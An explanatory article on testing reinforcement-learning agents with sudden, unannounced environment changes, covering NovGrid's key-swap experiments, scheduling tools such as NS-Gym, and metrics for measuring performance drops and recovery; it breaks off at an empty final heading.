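# Sudden Shocks and Abrupt Environment Changes as Tests of Reinforcement-Learning Agents

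## What is a sudden shock to a reinforcement-learning agent, and why test for it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. It has produced strong players of board games and video games, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) also lists uses in recommender systems, industrial heating and cooling, and the control of fusion reactors. Developers usually train and score an agent in the same world, whose rules don't change. In a shock test, the tester changes the rules partway through without telling the agent, and records how far its performance falls and whether it recovers.

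### The process an agent learns in

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, which is a number. For example, a small grid world might have a wall across the middle with a locked door in it. A yellow key and a blue key lie on the near side, and the goal square is on the far side. Only the yellow key opens the door. The state is everything that affects what happens next: where the agent stands, which way it faces, what it carries, where the keys lie, and whether the door is open. The agent can turn, step forward, pick something up or use a key. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

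The usual way to write down such a problem is as a Markov decision process, a tuple of five parts:

M = ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

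The agent's policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the total reward still to come, discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal on the twentieth step is worth about 0.83 and reaching it on the fortieth about 0.68. A good policy therefore goes directly to the yellow key, then to the door, then to the goal.

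P and R have no time index here, so the same action in the same state has the same odds of each outcome at the first step and at the millionth. This assumption is called stationarity. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, Padakandla (2020) counts it among the basic assumptions of the classical algorithms, but notes that agents in traffic management, inventory control and robotics often face changing conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that user behaviour, the weather and adversaries may also change while a system is running.

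### What a shock changes

A shock is a sudden, unannounced change in the environment's rules, observations, rewards or other agents. It may be temporary or permanent. In the notation above, one process M₀ gives way to another, M₁, at a change point T:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₀(s′ | s, a) for t ≤ T, and P₁(s′ | s, a) for t > T

The reward function can switch in the same way. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses this piecewise form for any number of changes. What the agent knows in advance also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), one learning algorithm receives the order of the environments but not the change points. A shock test normally withholds both the order and the change points.

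The grid with the two keys comes from *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for making sudden changes to simple grid worlds. The yellow key opens the door until an episode that the tester picks, and from then on only the blue key does. The grid looks the same as before, so the agent can detect the change only by encountering it. Walking, turning and picking things up still work as they did, and P₀ and P₁ differ only where the agent uses a key on the locked door, but this makes the old policy nearly worthless. Balloch points out that a small shift in the transitions often calls for a very different policy.

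Whether such a world counts as non-stationary depends partly on how it is described. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) treats the change as part of the state by adding a hidden variable for the environment's current phase, on which transitions, rewards and observations all depend. In the grid, this variable would be the colour of the key that works. The enlarged process can then have fixed rules, and the difficulty becomes that the agent cannot observe the phase directly. This description is useful for an agent that went through many switches in training, since it can learn that keys sometimes stop working and what to do about it. It makes little difference for an agent that has only met the yellow phase, because that agent has no data on any other.

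Balloch calls this harder case a novelty, defined as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that transforms a source environment into a target environment. "Sudden" implies a single boundary, with no intermediate versions to practise on. "Unanticipatable" is best read as relative to the agent, whose experience before the boundary gives it no way to predict the change, even though the tester chose when it would happen. "Previously unseen" rules out any earlier training on the target. A novelty is therefore a special kind of shock. If the yellow key later starts working again, that change is a second shock but not a novelty, because the agent has already experienced that environment.

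The word "transforms" implies that one specifiable change links the two worlds, so much of what the agent learned in the first still holds in the second and can help it adapt. Balloch's experiments also keep the reward for reaching the goal, the number of actions and the shape of the observations the same throughout, though shocks in general can change these.

### What the agent does next

A fixed agent's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine its policy, no longer change. Most deployed deep-learning systems are fixed. Balloch gives two examples from games. The professional player MaNa found a strategy that the StarCraft program AlphaStar could not counter, and researchers found a strategy that beat the Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15. Neither program learned to counter the new strategy.

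In the grid, the fixed agent fetches the yellow key and tries it on the door, but the door stays shut. If the policy depends only on the current observation, the agent is in the same situation as before and chooses its next action with the same probabilities. It can keep failing this way until the episode ends, unless the randomness in its policy happens to help. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, for 500,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, and then switched the keys. Without further learning, the agent scored about 0.05, compared with zero for an agent acting at random.

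A learning agent continues to update its weights after the shock. Because the yellow key no longer leads to a reward, the updates make the old route less likely and the agent tries other actions more often. Eventually it reaches the door with the blue key, and the reward strengthens that route instead. In the same experiment, the score was 0.22 after an update on a single episode. Performance took about 300,000 steps after the switch to level off, at a reward of 0.8, which was lower than before the switch. That is three-fifths as many steps as the original training run, which is a lot of experience for learning that the other key now works. The result comes from one algorithm on one very small grid, and Balloch and colleagues offer it as a lower bound for agents designed to handle change.

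An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour if its policy uses a record of past experience. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents with policies of the form π_θ(aₜ | oₜ, Cₜ), where θ is the weights, oₜ is the current observation and Cₜ is the context, a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. In a fixed agent θₜ₊₁ = θₜ at every step, while a learning agent may have θₜ₊₁ ≠ θₜ. The context helps the agent at the door because it includes the failed first attempt, so a suitable policy could switch to the blue key within the same episode. More context usually means more information in a stationary task, but after a shock some of it is misleading, such as the record of earlier successes with the yellow key.

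Robustness means keeping performance up under a change without learning anything new. Adaptation means changing behaviour after a change so that performance recovers, either by updating weights or by using recent experience. If the goal moves, an agent trained on randomised grids may lose very little performance, as Balloch and colleagues point out, and that is robustness. If the key changes instead, an agent that turns to the blue key because the yellow one has just failed is adapting, even if its weights stay the same. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*.

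Robustness is easier to arrange than adaptation, since it can take no more than a wider variety of training scenarios. Balloch objects that this has limits, and that in a complex task, training on enough variety to make adaptation unnecessary may require an impossible amount of data and computation. Adaptation does not require anyone to guess the change in advance, but the agent performs poorly while it relearns and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys what the network learned from the old. Which of these problems is worse surely depends on the job. For a robot working near people, 300,000 steps of relearning may be unacceptable.

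### Noise, drift and unfamiliar levels

A world can be unpredictable and still be stationary. If the lock has always jammed one time in ten, P includes that probability, and an agent can learn to try again. Changes in the data are also not a shock if the rule that generates the data stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule, so what the agent sees changes from step to step without any shift. Replacing that rule with random moves, or with moves of two cells, would be a shift. A change in the amount of noise can also be a shock, as when a lock that never jammed starts to jam half the time.

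Gradual drift changes the rules in small steps. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models it with a hidden parameter that alters the transitions as it changes, for example by following a noisy sine wave. A yellow key that wears out and fails slightly more often each week would be a simpler kind of drift, and it would give a learning agent some warning. The boundary between drift and sudden change is not sharp, because any drift can be divided into small jumps, and whether a jump counts as sudden seems to depend on how fast the agent learns. *Tracking Drift* (2026) deals with this by testing agents separately under steady, abrupt, linear, periodic and mixed patterns of change.

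Starting in an unfamiliar level is also different from a sudden shock. If the blue key is the right one from the first step of a test episode, the agent faces a world unlike its training world, but that world does not change during the episode. A change partway through can be harder to handle. Kauvar and colleagues let an agent that received only internal rewards for exploring roam an empty simulated arena for 500,000 steps, after which a magenta ball appeared. In a second version, the ball was there from the start. The agent took ten times longer to interact with the ball when it appeared late. Animals show the opposite pattern and approach a new object sooner if they already know the place without it. Kauvar and colleagues trace the problem largely to the agent's store of past experience. The agent drew training examples uniformly from this store, so it spent too much of its training on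 old material. Prior experience of the old world can thus be a handicap, and a test that starts every episode in the altered world can fail to reveal this.

### Why ordinary scores miss the problem

A score from the training world measures return only under the transition function P₀. Suppose one policy for the grid is "fetch the yellow key and open the door", and a second policy adds "and if the door stays shut, fetch the blue key". As long as the yellow key works, both policies act the same way and earn identical returns, so further testing in that world cannot distinguish them. Switching which key opens the door would distinguish them, because only the second policy would then fetch the blue key.

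The yellow key did open the door, but an agent can also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied success in training but did not cause it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, discuss Pong, the table-tennis video game. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so its position tells the agent roughly where the ball is, and earlier work had found that agents learn to use it. In the unmodified game this does no harm, so the score does not reveal it. When the opponent is hidden, or made to stand still after it returns the ball, performance drops, even though the ball is still fully visible. Maps of the image regions that influence the agent's choices highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. For this reason Blüml and colleagues hold that only altering the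 game exposes the reliance. Their alterations are in place from the start of an episode, so these are static perturbation tests and not shocks, but the same argument applies to shocks.

A shock test can show how far an agent's performance falls, whether the agent detects the change, and whether it recovers. If measured before the agent learns anything new, the fall shows how much the old policy depended on what the tester changed.

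It is harder to tell from a score whether an agent has noticed a change. Balloch treats detecting a change and adapting to it as separate problems, and points out that an agent can adapt without explicit detection, as the PPO agent did by continuing to learn. When a change makes the task easier, an agent can also fail to notice it without its return falling. If the locked door is unlocked, the old route still works, and an agent that never explores may keep fetching a key it no longer needs.

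The size of the initial drop in performance does not determine how well an agent recovers. Wibowo and colleagues ran learning agents on a 30-by-30 grid and introduced a change at episode 250. With deep Q-learning, one of the algorithms they tested, shifting the agent's field of view by one cell caused the sharpest drop, but performance partly recovered. Moving the agent's starting position from the bottom of the grid to the right side caused a smaller initial drop, but success stayed well below its level before the change for the remaining episodes.

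## What can a tester change, and how is the change introduced?

A tester can change what an agent observes by shifting its field of view, or change the states in which its episodes begin by moving its starting position. The tester can also change what actions do, how the physical world behaves, what earns reward and how other agents act. Each change makes a different part of the agent's knowledge out of date.

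### The parts that can change

In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues consider a robot vehicle that must reach a destination in a warehouse without collisions. They list hazards missing from its training, including noisy sensors, faults in the vehicle, a changed layout, and workers or other robots nearby. They trace each hazard to one or two components of the Markov decision process so that engineers can deal with it separately. A tester can work in reverse, by picking a component and asking what real event would change it.

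A shock to the observations corrupts what the agent receives without changing the environment itself. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks in which a sensor can stick at its last value or drop to zero. If a robot's knee sensor sticks, the robot may keep correcting for an angle the knee no longer has.

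A tester can also change what the agent's commands do, for example by swapping "turn left" and "turn right" in the grid with the two keys. Run and Ding consider such changes especially hard for agents that act from a record of past events, because every recorded action now produces a different movement.

A shock to the dynamics changes the physics but keeps the commands the same. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In *NS-Gym*, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the pole's mass from 0.1 to 1.0 during the episode, so the same push had a different effect. Mathematically, swapped commands and a heavier pole both change the transition function P.

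A reward shock changes what counts as success. Suppose a grid has a green square and a red square, and only the green one gives a reward. If the tester moves the reward to the red square, every door and command works as before, but the old route earns nothing. Only the rewards reveal this change, so a fixed agent whose policy depends on observations alone cannot detect it. A reward shock is therefore a fair test of adaptation only for agents that receive the reward and can use it.

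Other agents can change too. Balloch and colleagues mention an adversary that starts to cooperate, or a partner that turns adversarial. For the agent under test, other agents are part of the environment, so a change in their behaviour is also a change in P. But other agents may also respond to what the tested agent does next, in which case the rules keep changing after the change point. NovGrid doesn't cover this case, although Balloch calls it one of the most prevalent sources of novelty for autonomous agents.

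### How NovGrid classifies changes

Balloch and colleagues classify changes along three dimensions, one of which is whether the change affects objects or actions. Objects are whatever the agent doesn't control, such as keys, doors and lava. An action change alters either the conditions under which an action works or its effect.

Changes also differ in whether they affect a property of one object or a relation between objects. Changing whether a door is locked affects only that door, so Balloch and colleagues call it unary. Changing which key fits which door is non-unary because it affects a relation between two objects.

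The last dimension is how the change affects the length of the best solution. A barrier change makes it longer, a delta change leaves it the same, and a shortcut change makes it shorter. Together, the dimensions give twelve combinations. NovGrid's eleven built-in changes cover all twelve because the change that toggles a door's lock can either lock or unlock it.

| What changes | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
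|---|---|---|---|
| Object, single property | An unlocked door becomes locked | The goal moves | A locked door becomes unlocked |
| Object, relation | The door needs two keys instead of one | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes harmless |
| Action, single property | The agent must give the pick-up command twice | The agent can handle only blue objects, where before it could handle only yellow ones | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
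| Action, relation | Actions sometimes fail at random | Carrying an object alters the agent's speed | Each forward move covers two squares |

The classification helps testers avoid a set of tests that are all of one type, but some placements are debatable. Balloch and colleagues describe the longer reach as a change to a relation between agent and object, yet they place it among the single-property changes. The column labels also depend on the grid's layout. Moving the goal is a delta change only if the new location is as far away as the old one. Making lava harmless shortens the route only if a shorter route crosses the lava.

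Balloch and colleagues suggest changing the agent's speed so that it moves twice as fast as usual with empty hands and half as fast when it carries something, such as a key. If only walking takes time, the best route takes as long as before when the agent walks two-thirds of the distance empty-handed. If it carries the key for more than a third of the distance, the route takes longer and the change is a barrier. A tester should therefore work out the shortest solution in the actual grid before and after the change.

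A shortcut change can also hurt an agent at first, even though it improves the best available solution. When each forward move starts covering two squares, the goal takes fewer steps to reach, but an agent that learned to move one square at a time may overshoot its turns.

NovGrid deliberately leaves out several kinds of change. The agent's mission stays fixed, which excludes reward shocks. The classification also doesn't separate a change to one door from a change to all doors, though Balloch and colleagues expect agents to react to them differently. Balloch's thesis discusses "nuisance" novelties, which leave the best solution unchanged, but doesn't test them. They seem worth including because an agent that relearns everything whenever something looks different would do badly on them.

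### How the swap works

NovGrid extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. MiniGrid rebuilds its grid at the start of every episode. It does so with a function called `reset`, which in turn calls `_gen_grid`, the function that lays out the walls, doors, keys and goal. NovGrid is a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the original world, and it makes use of this rebuilding:

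1. The tester writes a new grid-generation function, `_post_novelty_gen_grid`, that builds the changed world. NovGrid supplies only an empty template for it, along with modified objects such as doors that accept a key of another colour.
2. The tester wraps the original world and sets `novelty_injection_episode`, the number of the episode at which the change should happen.
3. The wrapper keeps track of the episodes. Until the chosen one, it calls the original `reset` and `_gen_grid`, and the agent trains as usual.
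4. From the chosen episode on, the wrapper calls `_post_novelty_reset` and `_post_novelty_gen_grid` instead, which overwrite the old world with the new one.

The agent receives no message about the switch, and training continues through it without a break. The switch happens when the grid is rebuilt, so it always falls between two episodes. Balloch and colleagues describe a one-way switch, so a tester who wants to restore the old world has to add that step.

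In a physics simulation, a tester can overwrite a number such as a mass or a friction coefficient, and in Atari games, testers edit values in the game's memory.

### When the change arrives

If the change falls between episodes, a fixed agent that has no memory, or loses its memory at the end of each episode, carries nothing over from the old world. Every later episode takes place entirely in the new world, so the test is the same as a static perturbation test. A learning agent carries over weights that it trained on the old rules, so the same change is a real shock to it.

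A change within an episode also leaves the agent in a situation that the old rules produced. It may be holding the yellow key in front of the door when the lock changes, or the pole may already be tilting when it becomes heavier. An agent with memory then has evidence from before and after the change in the same history. Run and Ding distinguish three designs. If the tester announces the new task at the start of an episode, the test mainly shows whether the agent can follow a description. If the task changes partway through but the tester clears the agent's history at that moment, the test shows how fast the agent learns from an empty history. Only the third design, which keeps the old history, shows whether the agent can tell which of its memories still apply.

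The step at which the change occurs also matters. In Keplinger and colleagues' single-change experiments, the pole gained its extra mass after the agent's first decision, in an episode that could last 2,500 steps. This is formally a change within an episode, but the agent gathers hardly any evidence about the old rules and there is almost no earlier performance to compare with, so the experiment is close to a static perturbation test. A change at step 500 would test how the agent responds after experience with the old rules, though some agents might drop the pole before then and never experience the shock.

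A learning agent should normally master the original task before the change is introduced. Otherwise, a low score afterwards may only mean that the agent hadn't finished learning. In later experiments, Balloch trained the agents until most runs of every algorithm had levelled off, which meant waiting 5 million steps for the key-changing task, and generally excluded from the results any runs that had not. The unit of time also affects the comparison. NovGrid measures time in episodes, and in the original experiment 500,000 steps made up just under 2,000 episodes, or about 250 steps each. An agent that solves the grid quickly has shorter episodes, so by a given episode it has had less experience than a slow agent.

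A tester can change the environment once to see whether the agent recovers, or repeatedly to see whether it can keep adapting. If the changes come faster than the agent can recover, its average score mostly reflects its performance while relearning. Repeated changes can also bring back an earlier environment, where the agent benefits from having kept what it learned. Run and Ding point out that an agent that uses only recent experience can do very well if earlier conditions never return, while one that keeps everything can do very well if they do. They recommend that a test of memory include one case where the agent should discard old experience and one where it should recover it.

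The best response to a change depends on whether the change is temporary. After a permanent change, the agent eventually has to learn the new rules. If a sensor fails for 50 steps and then works again, the agent may do better to rely on its other sensors and wait. An agent that quickly adjusts its weights to the faulty readings could perform worse once the sensor recovers. A test that ends before the sensor recovers would miss this.

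### Random change points

If the change always comes at step 200, an agent that trains on many such episodes can learn to expect it then. NS-Gym makes this easy because its observations include the number of steps since the episode began. An agent that has never experienced the change can't learn the schedule, but a fixed time still tests it in only one kind of situation, such as when it has just picked up the key. Choosing the time at random in each episode avoids both problems.

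A common method is to draw the lengths of the stable periods from a geometric distribution. Before each episode there is a fixed probability p that the rules change, as if the tester tossed a biased coin. The probability that a stable period lasts exactly k episodes is then

P(L = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p

and its average length is 1/p. The distribution has no memory. However long the rules have stayed the same, the probability of a change before the next episode is still p, so an agent can't infer from the time elapsed that a change is due.

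*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) used this scheme to test a method that restarts a learning algorithm whenever it detects a change. Each run lasted T = 50,000 episodes, with p = T^(−ξ) and ξ set to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. With ξ = 0.8, a stable period lasts about 5,700 episodes on average and a run contains about nine changes. With ξ = 0.4, a stable period averages 76 episodes and a run contains about 660 changes. Earlier studies cited in the paper used 5 and 20 changes.

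The lengths of these periods vary widely around the average. With ξ = 0.4, about one stable period in eight ends within ten episodes, which is probably too soon for any method to detect the change and relearn. The mathematical guarantees for DARLING assume a minimum gap between changes, and Gerogiannis and colleagues note that almost all of their experiments violate this and their other assumptions. DARLING still earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. Random schedules also add chance variation to the results, so it makes sense to give every agent the same change points.

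The geometric distribution keeps the probability of a change constant at every step, which isn't always realistic. A worn bearing becomes more likely to fail the longer it has run, so the probability of a change should rise over time in a schedule for that kind of shock.

### Tools for scheduling changes

NS-Gym is the most flexible of the available tools on timing. It adds changes to the environments of Gymnasium, a widely used library, and lets a tester set when a parameter changes separately from how it changes. A scheduler function returns true or false at every time step. Whenever it returns true, an update function changes the parameter, so changes can happen at any step within an episode, once or many times. In one of Keplinger and colleagues' examples, the pole gains 0.1 units of mass at every step, while gravity changes by a random amount every third step. For a single shock, a tester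 could write a scheduler that returns true only at step 200 and an update function that sets the mass to 1.0. The adjustable parameters that Keplinger and colleagues list are all quantities such as masses, forces and transition probabilities, so NS-Gym is mainly a tool for shocks to the dynamics.

A tester can also give the agent one of three levels of information about the change: a signal that something changed, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the environment for planning. A shock test must withhold all three, but repeating it with the information provided helps explain a failure. An agent that copes well only when informed has trouble detecting the change, while one that does badly either way has trouble responding to it.

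In the Real-World RL Suite, physical properties such as pole length or ground friction change only after a set number of episodes. The changes can follow patterns such as a random walk, a steady drift, or a cycle that imitates equipment wearing out until someone replaces it. Sensor and action faults occur within an episode. The tester sets the probability of a fault and the number of steps it lasts, but not when it begins. If these faults are present with the same probability throughout training, they are part of the stationary rules, like the lock that jams one time in ten. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used them this way to see how well agents learn with unreliable sensors. To turn the faults into a shock, a tester would have to train the agent with working sensors and switch the faults on later.

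*CARL* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2021) presents a collection of environments with 131 adjustable features, such as gravity, friction and mass. About 98% of the features affect the dynamics and 5% affect the reward, with some affecting both. Each setting is treated as a separate world with fixed rules, so the features can change between episodes but not within one. CARL is mainly meant for testing whether agents generalise to unfamiliar settings, but a tester can create a shock by training a learning agent in one setting and then moving it to another without notice. The tester also has to hide the features, since CARL can include them in what the agent observes.

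### Checking what is still possible

A shock test is only informative if some policy can still succeed after the change. If the tester makes the lock require a blue key but forgets to put one in the grid, every agent scores zero, and the tester can't tell an agent that adapts well from one that doesn't adapt at all. This kind of mistake is harder to spot in a physics simulation. The Real-World RL Suite has a setting that tightens the safety limits on a robot's movements, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that its extreme value probably makes the task unsolvable.

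If the change happens during an episode, the tester needs to check that the new world is solvable from the states agents are likely to be in at that moment, as well as from the start. Suppose the agent has left the blue key behind and passed through the door, which then locks behind it. If the only way to the goal is back through that door, the agent can no longer succeed.

Even if the task is solvable, the best possible score may have changed. If a barrier change lengthens the best route from 20 steps to 40, discounting alone lowers the best return from 0.83 to 0.68. An agent that reaches 0.68 after the change has recovered completely, although its score is still well below the old one. If a shortcut change instead cuts the best route from 40 steps to 20, an agent that stays at 0.68 has lost nothing but is missing a better route. The key switch in NovGrid is a delta change, so the PPO agent's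 lower final score of 0.8 suggests incomplete relearning rather than a harder task.

Keplinger and colleagues express the comparison as regret:

Regret = J₁(π₁*) − J₁(π₀*)

Here J₁ is the expected return in the changed world, π₁* is the best policy for that world, and π₀* is the best policy for the old one. The regret is the return an agent loses by continuing to use π₀* after the change. π₁* is usually unknown, so NS-Gym instead takes several policies that worked in the old world and averages how much their scores change in the new one. This average roughly indicates how disruptive the change is, but not how much return an agent could recover.

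An agent may score lower after a change partly because the task has become harder. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. At the start, it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7. After its first move, the tester changed this probability to 0.8 or 0.4. An agent trained with double deep Q-learning averaged 0.91 on the less slippery lake and 0.22 on the more slippery one. But the best of the other agents also dropped, from 0.97 to 0.67, so a good part of the difference may come from the lake. In CartPole, no agent came close to the limit of 2,500 steps after the pole became heavier, and the best averaged about 600 with a mass of 1.0. It isn't clear from these scores whether it was possible to balance that pole for longer.

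In a small grid, a tester can compute the best score exactly by searching all the routes. In larger environments, the practical option is to train new agents from scratch in the changed world for a long time and use the best result as the reference. This result is only a lower limit on the best possible score, because the new agents may also have missed the best solution.

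## How are the damage and the recovery measured?

A shock test produces a curve of an agent's return over time, before and after the shock. Testers reduce each curve to a few scores to compare agents, but two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. Testers also need to show that the shock caused the drop, since returns rise and fall for other reasons.

### Scores for the drop and the recovery

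NovGrid comes with four scores, which Balloch defines as follows:

- Resilience is the agent's best performance before the shock minus its performance after the shock without any further learning.
- One-shot adaptive performance is its performance after one episode of experience in the changed world.
- Asymptotic adaptive performance is the level at which its performance settles after the shock.
- Adaptive efficiency is the number of environment steps it takes to get there. In practice, Balloch counts the steps until the agent reaches 95% of maximum performance in the changed world.

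Despite the names, lower is better for both resilience, which is a loss, and adaptive efficiency, which is a length of time. In the original NovGrid paper, however, Balloch and colleagues defined resilience as the unadapted agent's score after the shock minus a random agent's score, so higher was better. Their PPO agent scored 0.05 after the key switch, which is low resilience by that definition. By the later definition, its resilience would be above 0.75, which is equally poor. Published resilience figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

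None of the four scores takes account of how well the agent had learned the original task. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), a study that also appears as a chapter of Balloch's thesis, compared PPO agents that explore in different ways. Many of the agents that looked best after the shock had done badly before it. The study's explanation is that a network which hasn't fully settled on one task changes more easily to fit another. It therefore introduced a score that counts both periods, the transfer area under the curve:

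Tr-AUC = ½ × [ max(r_S) + (1/K) × Σ r_T,i ], summing over i = 1, …, K

Here max(r_S) is the agent's final performance on the original task, r_T,i is its performance at step i after the shock, and K is the number of steps counted, which the study set to the average adaptive efficiency of the slowest algorithm in the comparison. Half of the score therefore comes from final performance on the original task, and the other half from average performance over the first K steps after the shock. The reason for the penalty didn't hold in every case. When the simulated walking robot's thighs suddenly became longer, the agents that had walked better before the change also tended to walk better after it.

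*Tracking Drift* uses two other scores. One is the recovery time after abrupt changes, as a share of the whole training run:

Recovery time = (1/N) × Σ (t_recover,i − t_change,i)

N is the total number of training steps, t_change,i is the i-th change point, and t_recover,i is the first step after it at which performance returns to its earlier level. A value of 0.1 means the agent spent a tenth of its training recovering. Because the formula adds up the recovery times, a run with more changes will usually have a higher value, even if each recovery is just as fast.

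The other score is the drop-area ratio:

Drop-area ratio = 1 − AUC_changing / AUC_steady

AUC is the area under the curve of return against time, so it reflects everything the agent earned during the run. A ratio of 0.25 means the agent earned a quarter less than the same algorithm in an unchanging world. The ratio is negative if the agent earned more. The agent with the lower ratio isn't always the better one. In simulated robots with abrupt changes, one algorithm lost 30% and PPO lost 25%, but the first earned about a third more than PPO because it had started from a much higher level.

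### Two agents, opposite rankings

Suppose agents A and B both earn a reward of 100 per episode before a shock. A's reward falls to 40 in the first episode after the shock, then rises by 2.5 per episode until it levels off at 90. B's reward falls to 70 and stays there.

A's loss shrinks by 2.5 per episode, from 60 in the first to 12.5 in the twentieth, for a total of 725. After that, A loses 10 per episode. B loses 30 in every episode. The table uses the first episode after the shock as the measure of performance before any new learning, and its drop-area ratio includes only episodes after the shock.

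| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience (as a loss) | 60 | 30 | B |
| One-shot adaptive performance | 42.5 | 70 | B |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | 90 | 70 | A |
| Adaptive efficiency, against the agent's own later best | 20th episode | 1st episode | B |
| Return to the old level | Never | Never | Neither |
| Total loss after 20 episodes | 725 | 600 | B |
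| Total loss after 30 episodes | 825 | 900 | A |
| Drop-area ratio after 20 episodes | 0.36 | 0.30 | B |
| Drop-area ratio after 30 episodes | 0.28 | 0.30 | A |
| Tr-AUC with K = 20 episodes | 81.9 | 85.0 | B |
| Tr-AUC with K = 30 episodes | 86.3 | 85.0 | A |

A's total loss drops below B's in the 27th episode, so B is the better agent only if the old rules return before then. A tester who stops after 20 episodes will favour B without having tested longer changes, where A does better.

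Adaptive efficiency is the most misleading score here. A needs 20 episodes to reach 95% of its later best, while B appears to recover at once because it never regains any performance and so is already at its later best. The same thing seems to have happened in a real experiment, when lava became harmless in one of NovGrid's mazes. Two of the agents in *Is Exploration All You Need?* did not consistently find the new, shorter route, but the paper still reports that both adapted in about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. That is the length of two rounds of data collection, so it probably marks an early measurement at which the agents were already performing as well as they ever would.

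Using the same target for both agents avoids this problem. If recovery means reaching 85% of the level before the shock, A recovers in the 19th episode and B never does. The 85% figure is arbitrary, though, and neither agent recovers if the target is 95%. The tester should choose the target before seeing the results, and lower it if the changed world makes the old level impossible to reach.

Tr-AUC can rank the same two agents differently depending on which other agents are in the comparison. If A and B are the only agents, K is 20 episodes, because A is the slower one, and B scores higher. Adding a third agent that takes 30 episodes to converge would raise K to 30 and put A ahead of B, although A and B had not changed. The drop-area ratio depends on the length of the experiment. *Tracking Drift* calculates it over the whole run, so a long calm period before the shock makes the damage look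 smaller. With 70 calm episodes and 30 after the shock, the ratios would be only 0.08 for A and 0.09 for B.

Ending the recovery time at the first episode that reaches the old level is also unreliable when returns are noisy, since one lucky episode is enough. An agent may also take a few episodes to run into the change, and a simple rule would count it as recovered before its performance had dropped. Wibowo and colleagues avoid this by looking for the recovery only after performance has reached its lowest point. They report the immediate impact separately, and combine performance before and after the shock, performance at the end, recovery time and the amount regained into a single shift adaptation score. A single score is convenient for ranking, but calculating it requires deciding how much weight to give a fast recovery compared with a complete one. A hospital and a video-game company would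 probably choose different weights, so the separate figures seem more useful.

### Comparing with a run that had no shock

All these scores measure performance after the change point, but the shock may not explain all of the change. An agent might have reached a run of difficult levels at the same time. A learning agent can also become unstable on its own, and if it was still improving, its old score understates what it would have earned without the shock.

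Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose a method modelled on car crash tests. The tester runs a trained agent in a simulation, applies the shock at a chosen time T, and compares the result with a control run, which uses the same agent and the same random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) but has no shock. If the environment is deterministic, the two runs are identical up to T, so the control run shows what the agent would have earned without the shock. Simulation makes this comparison possible, whereas in medicine or economics nobody can observe the same patient or country both with and without a treatment.

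Fujimoto and colleagues measure the effect by difference-in-differences, a standard method from economics:

DiD = (S_after − S_before) − (C_after − C_before)

S is the average return in the runs with the shock, and C is the average return in the control runs. The effect of the shock is the change in S minus the change in C. Suppose a learning agent's S falls from 80 before the shock to 75 after it, while C rises from 80 to 90. The agent's return fell by 5 when it would have risen by 10 without the shock, so the effect is (75 − 80) − (90 − 80) = −15. This method works for a learning agent only if the agent also keeps learning in the control runs.

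The method relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which means that without the shock both groups would have changed by the same amount. With identical seeds in a deterministic world this holds automatically. S_before and C_before are also equal, so the formula reduces to

DiD = S_after − C_after

A tester with perfect control runs can subtract one average from the other. The longer formula is useful when the groups start at different levels, for example if the control runs are on a different physical robot, but then the tester has to argue for parallel trends.

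In the example above, the control runs would earn 100 throughout, so over 30 episodes the effect is −27.5 per episode for A and −30 for B. These averages don't reveal that A was improving and B wasn't, so Fujimoto and colleagues also draw three plots. The first shows the raw returns with and without the shock. The second shows the pointwise impact, which is the difference between the two at each episode, and the third shows the cumulative impact, which is the running total of those differences:

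Pointwise impact: D(t) = S(t) − C(t)

Cumulative impact: the sum of D from the change point up to t

For A, the pointwise impact rises from −60 to −10 and stays there. Its cumulative impact reaches −825 after 30 episodes and continues to fall by 10 per episode. The cumulative curve flattens only if the agent recovers completely, and it rises if the agent ends up performing better than it would have without the shock. Fujimoto and colleagues rank algorithms by cumulative impact at the end of the experiment, so the ranking can depend on when the experiment ends, as it does for A and B.

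### Forecasts when nobody controls the timing

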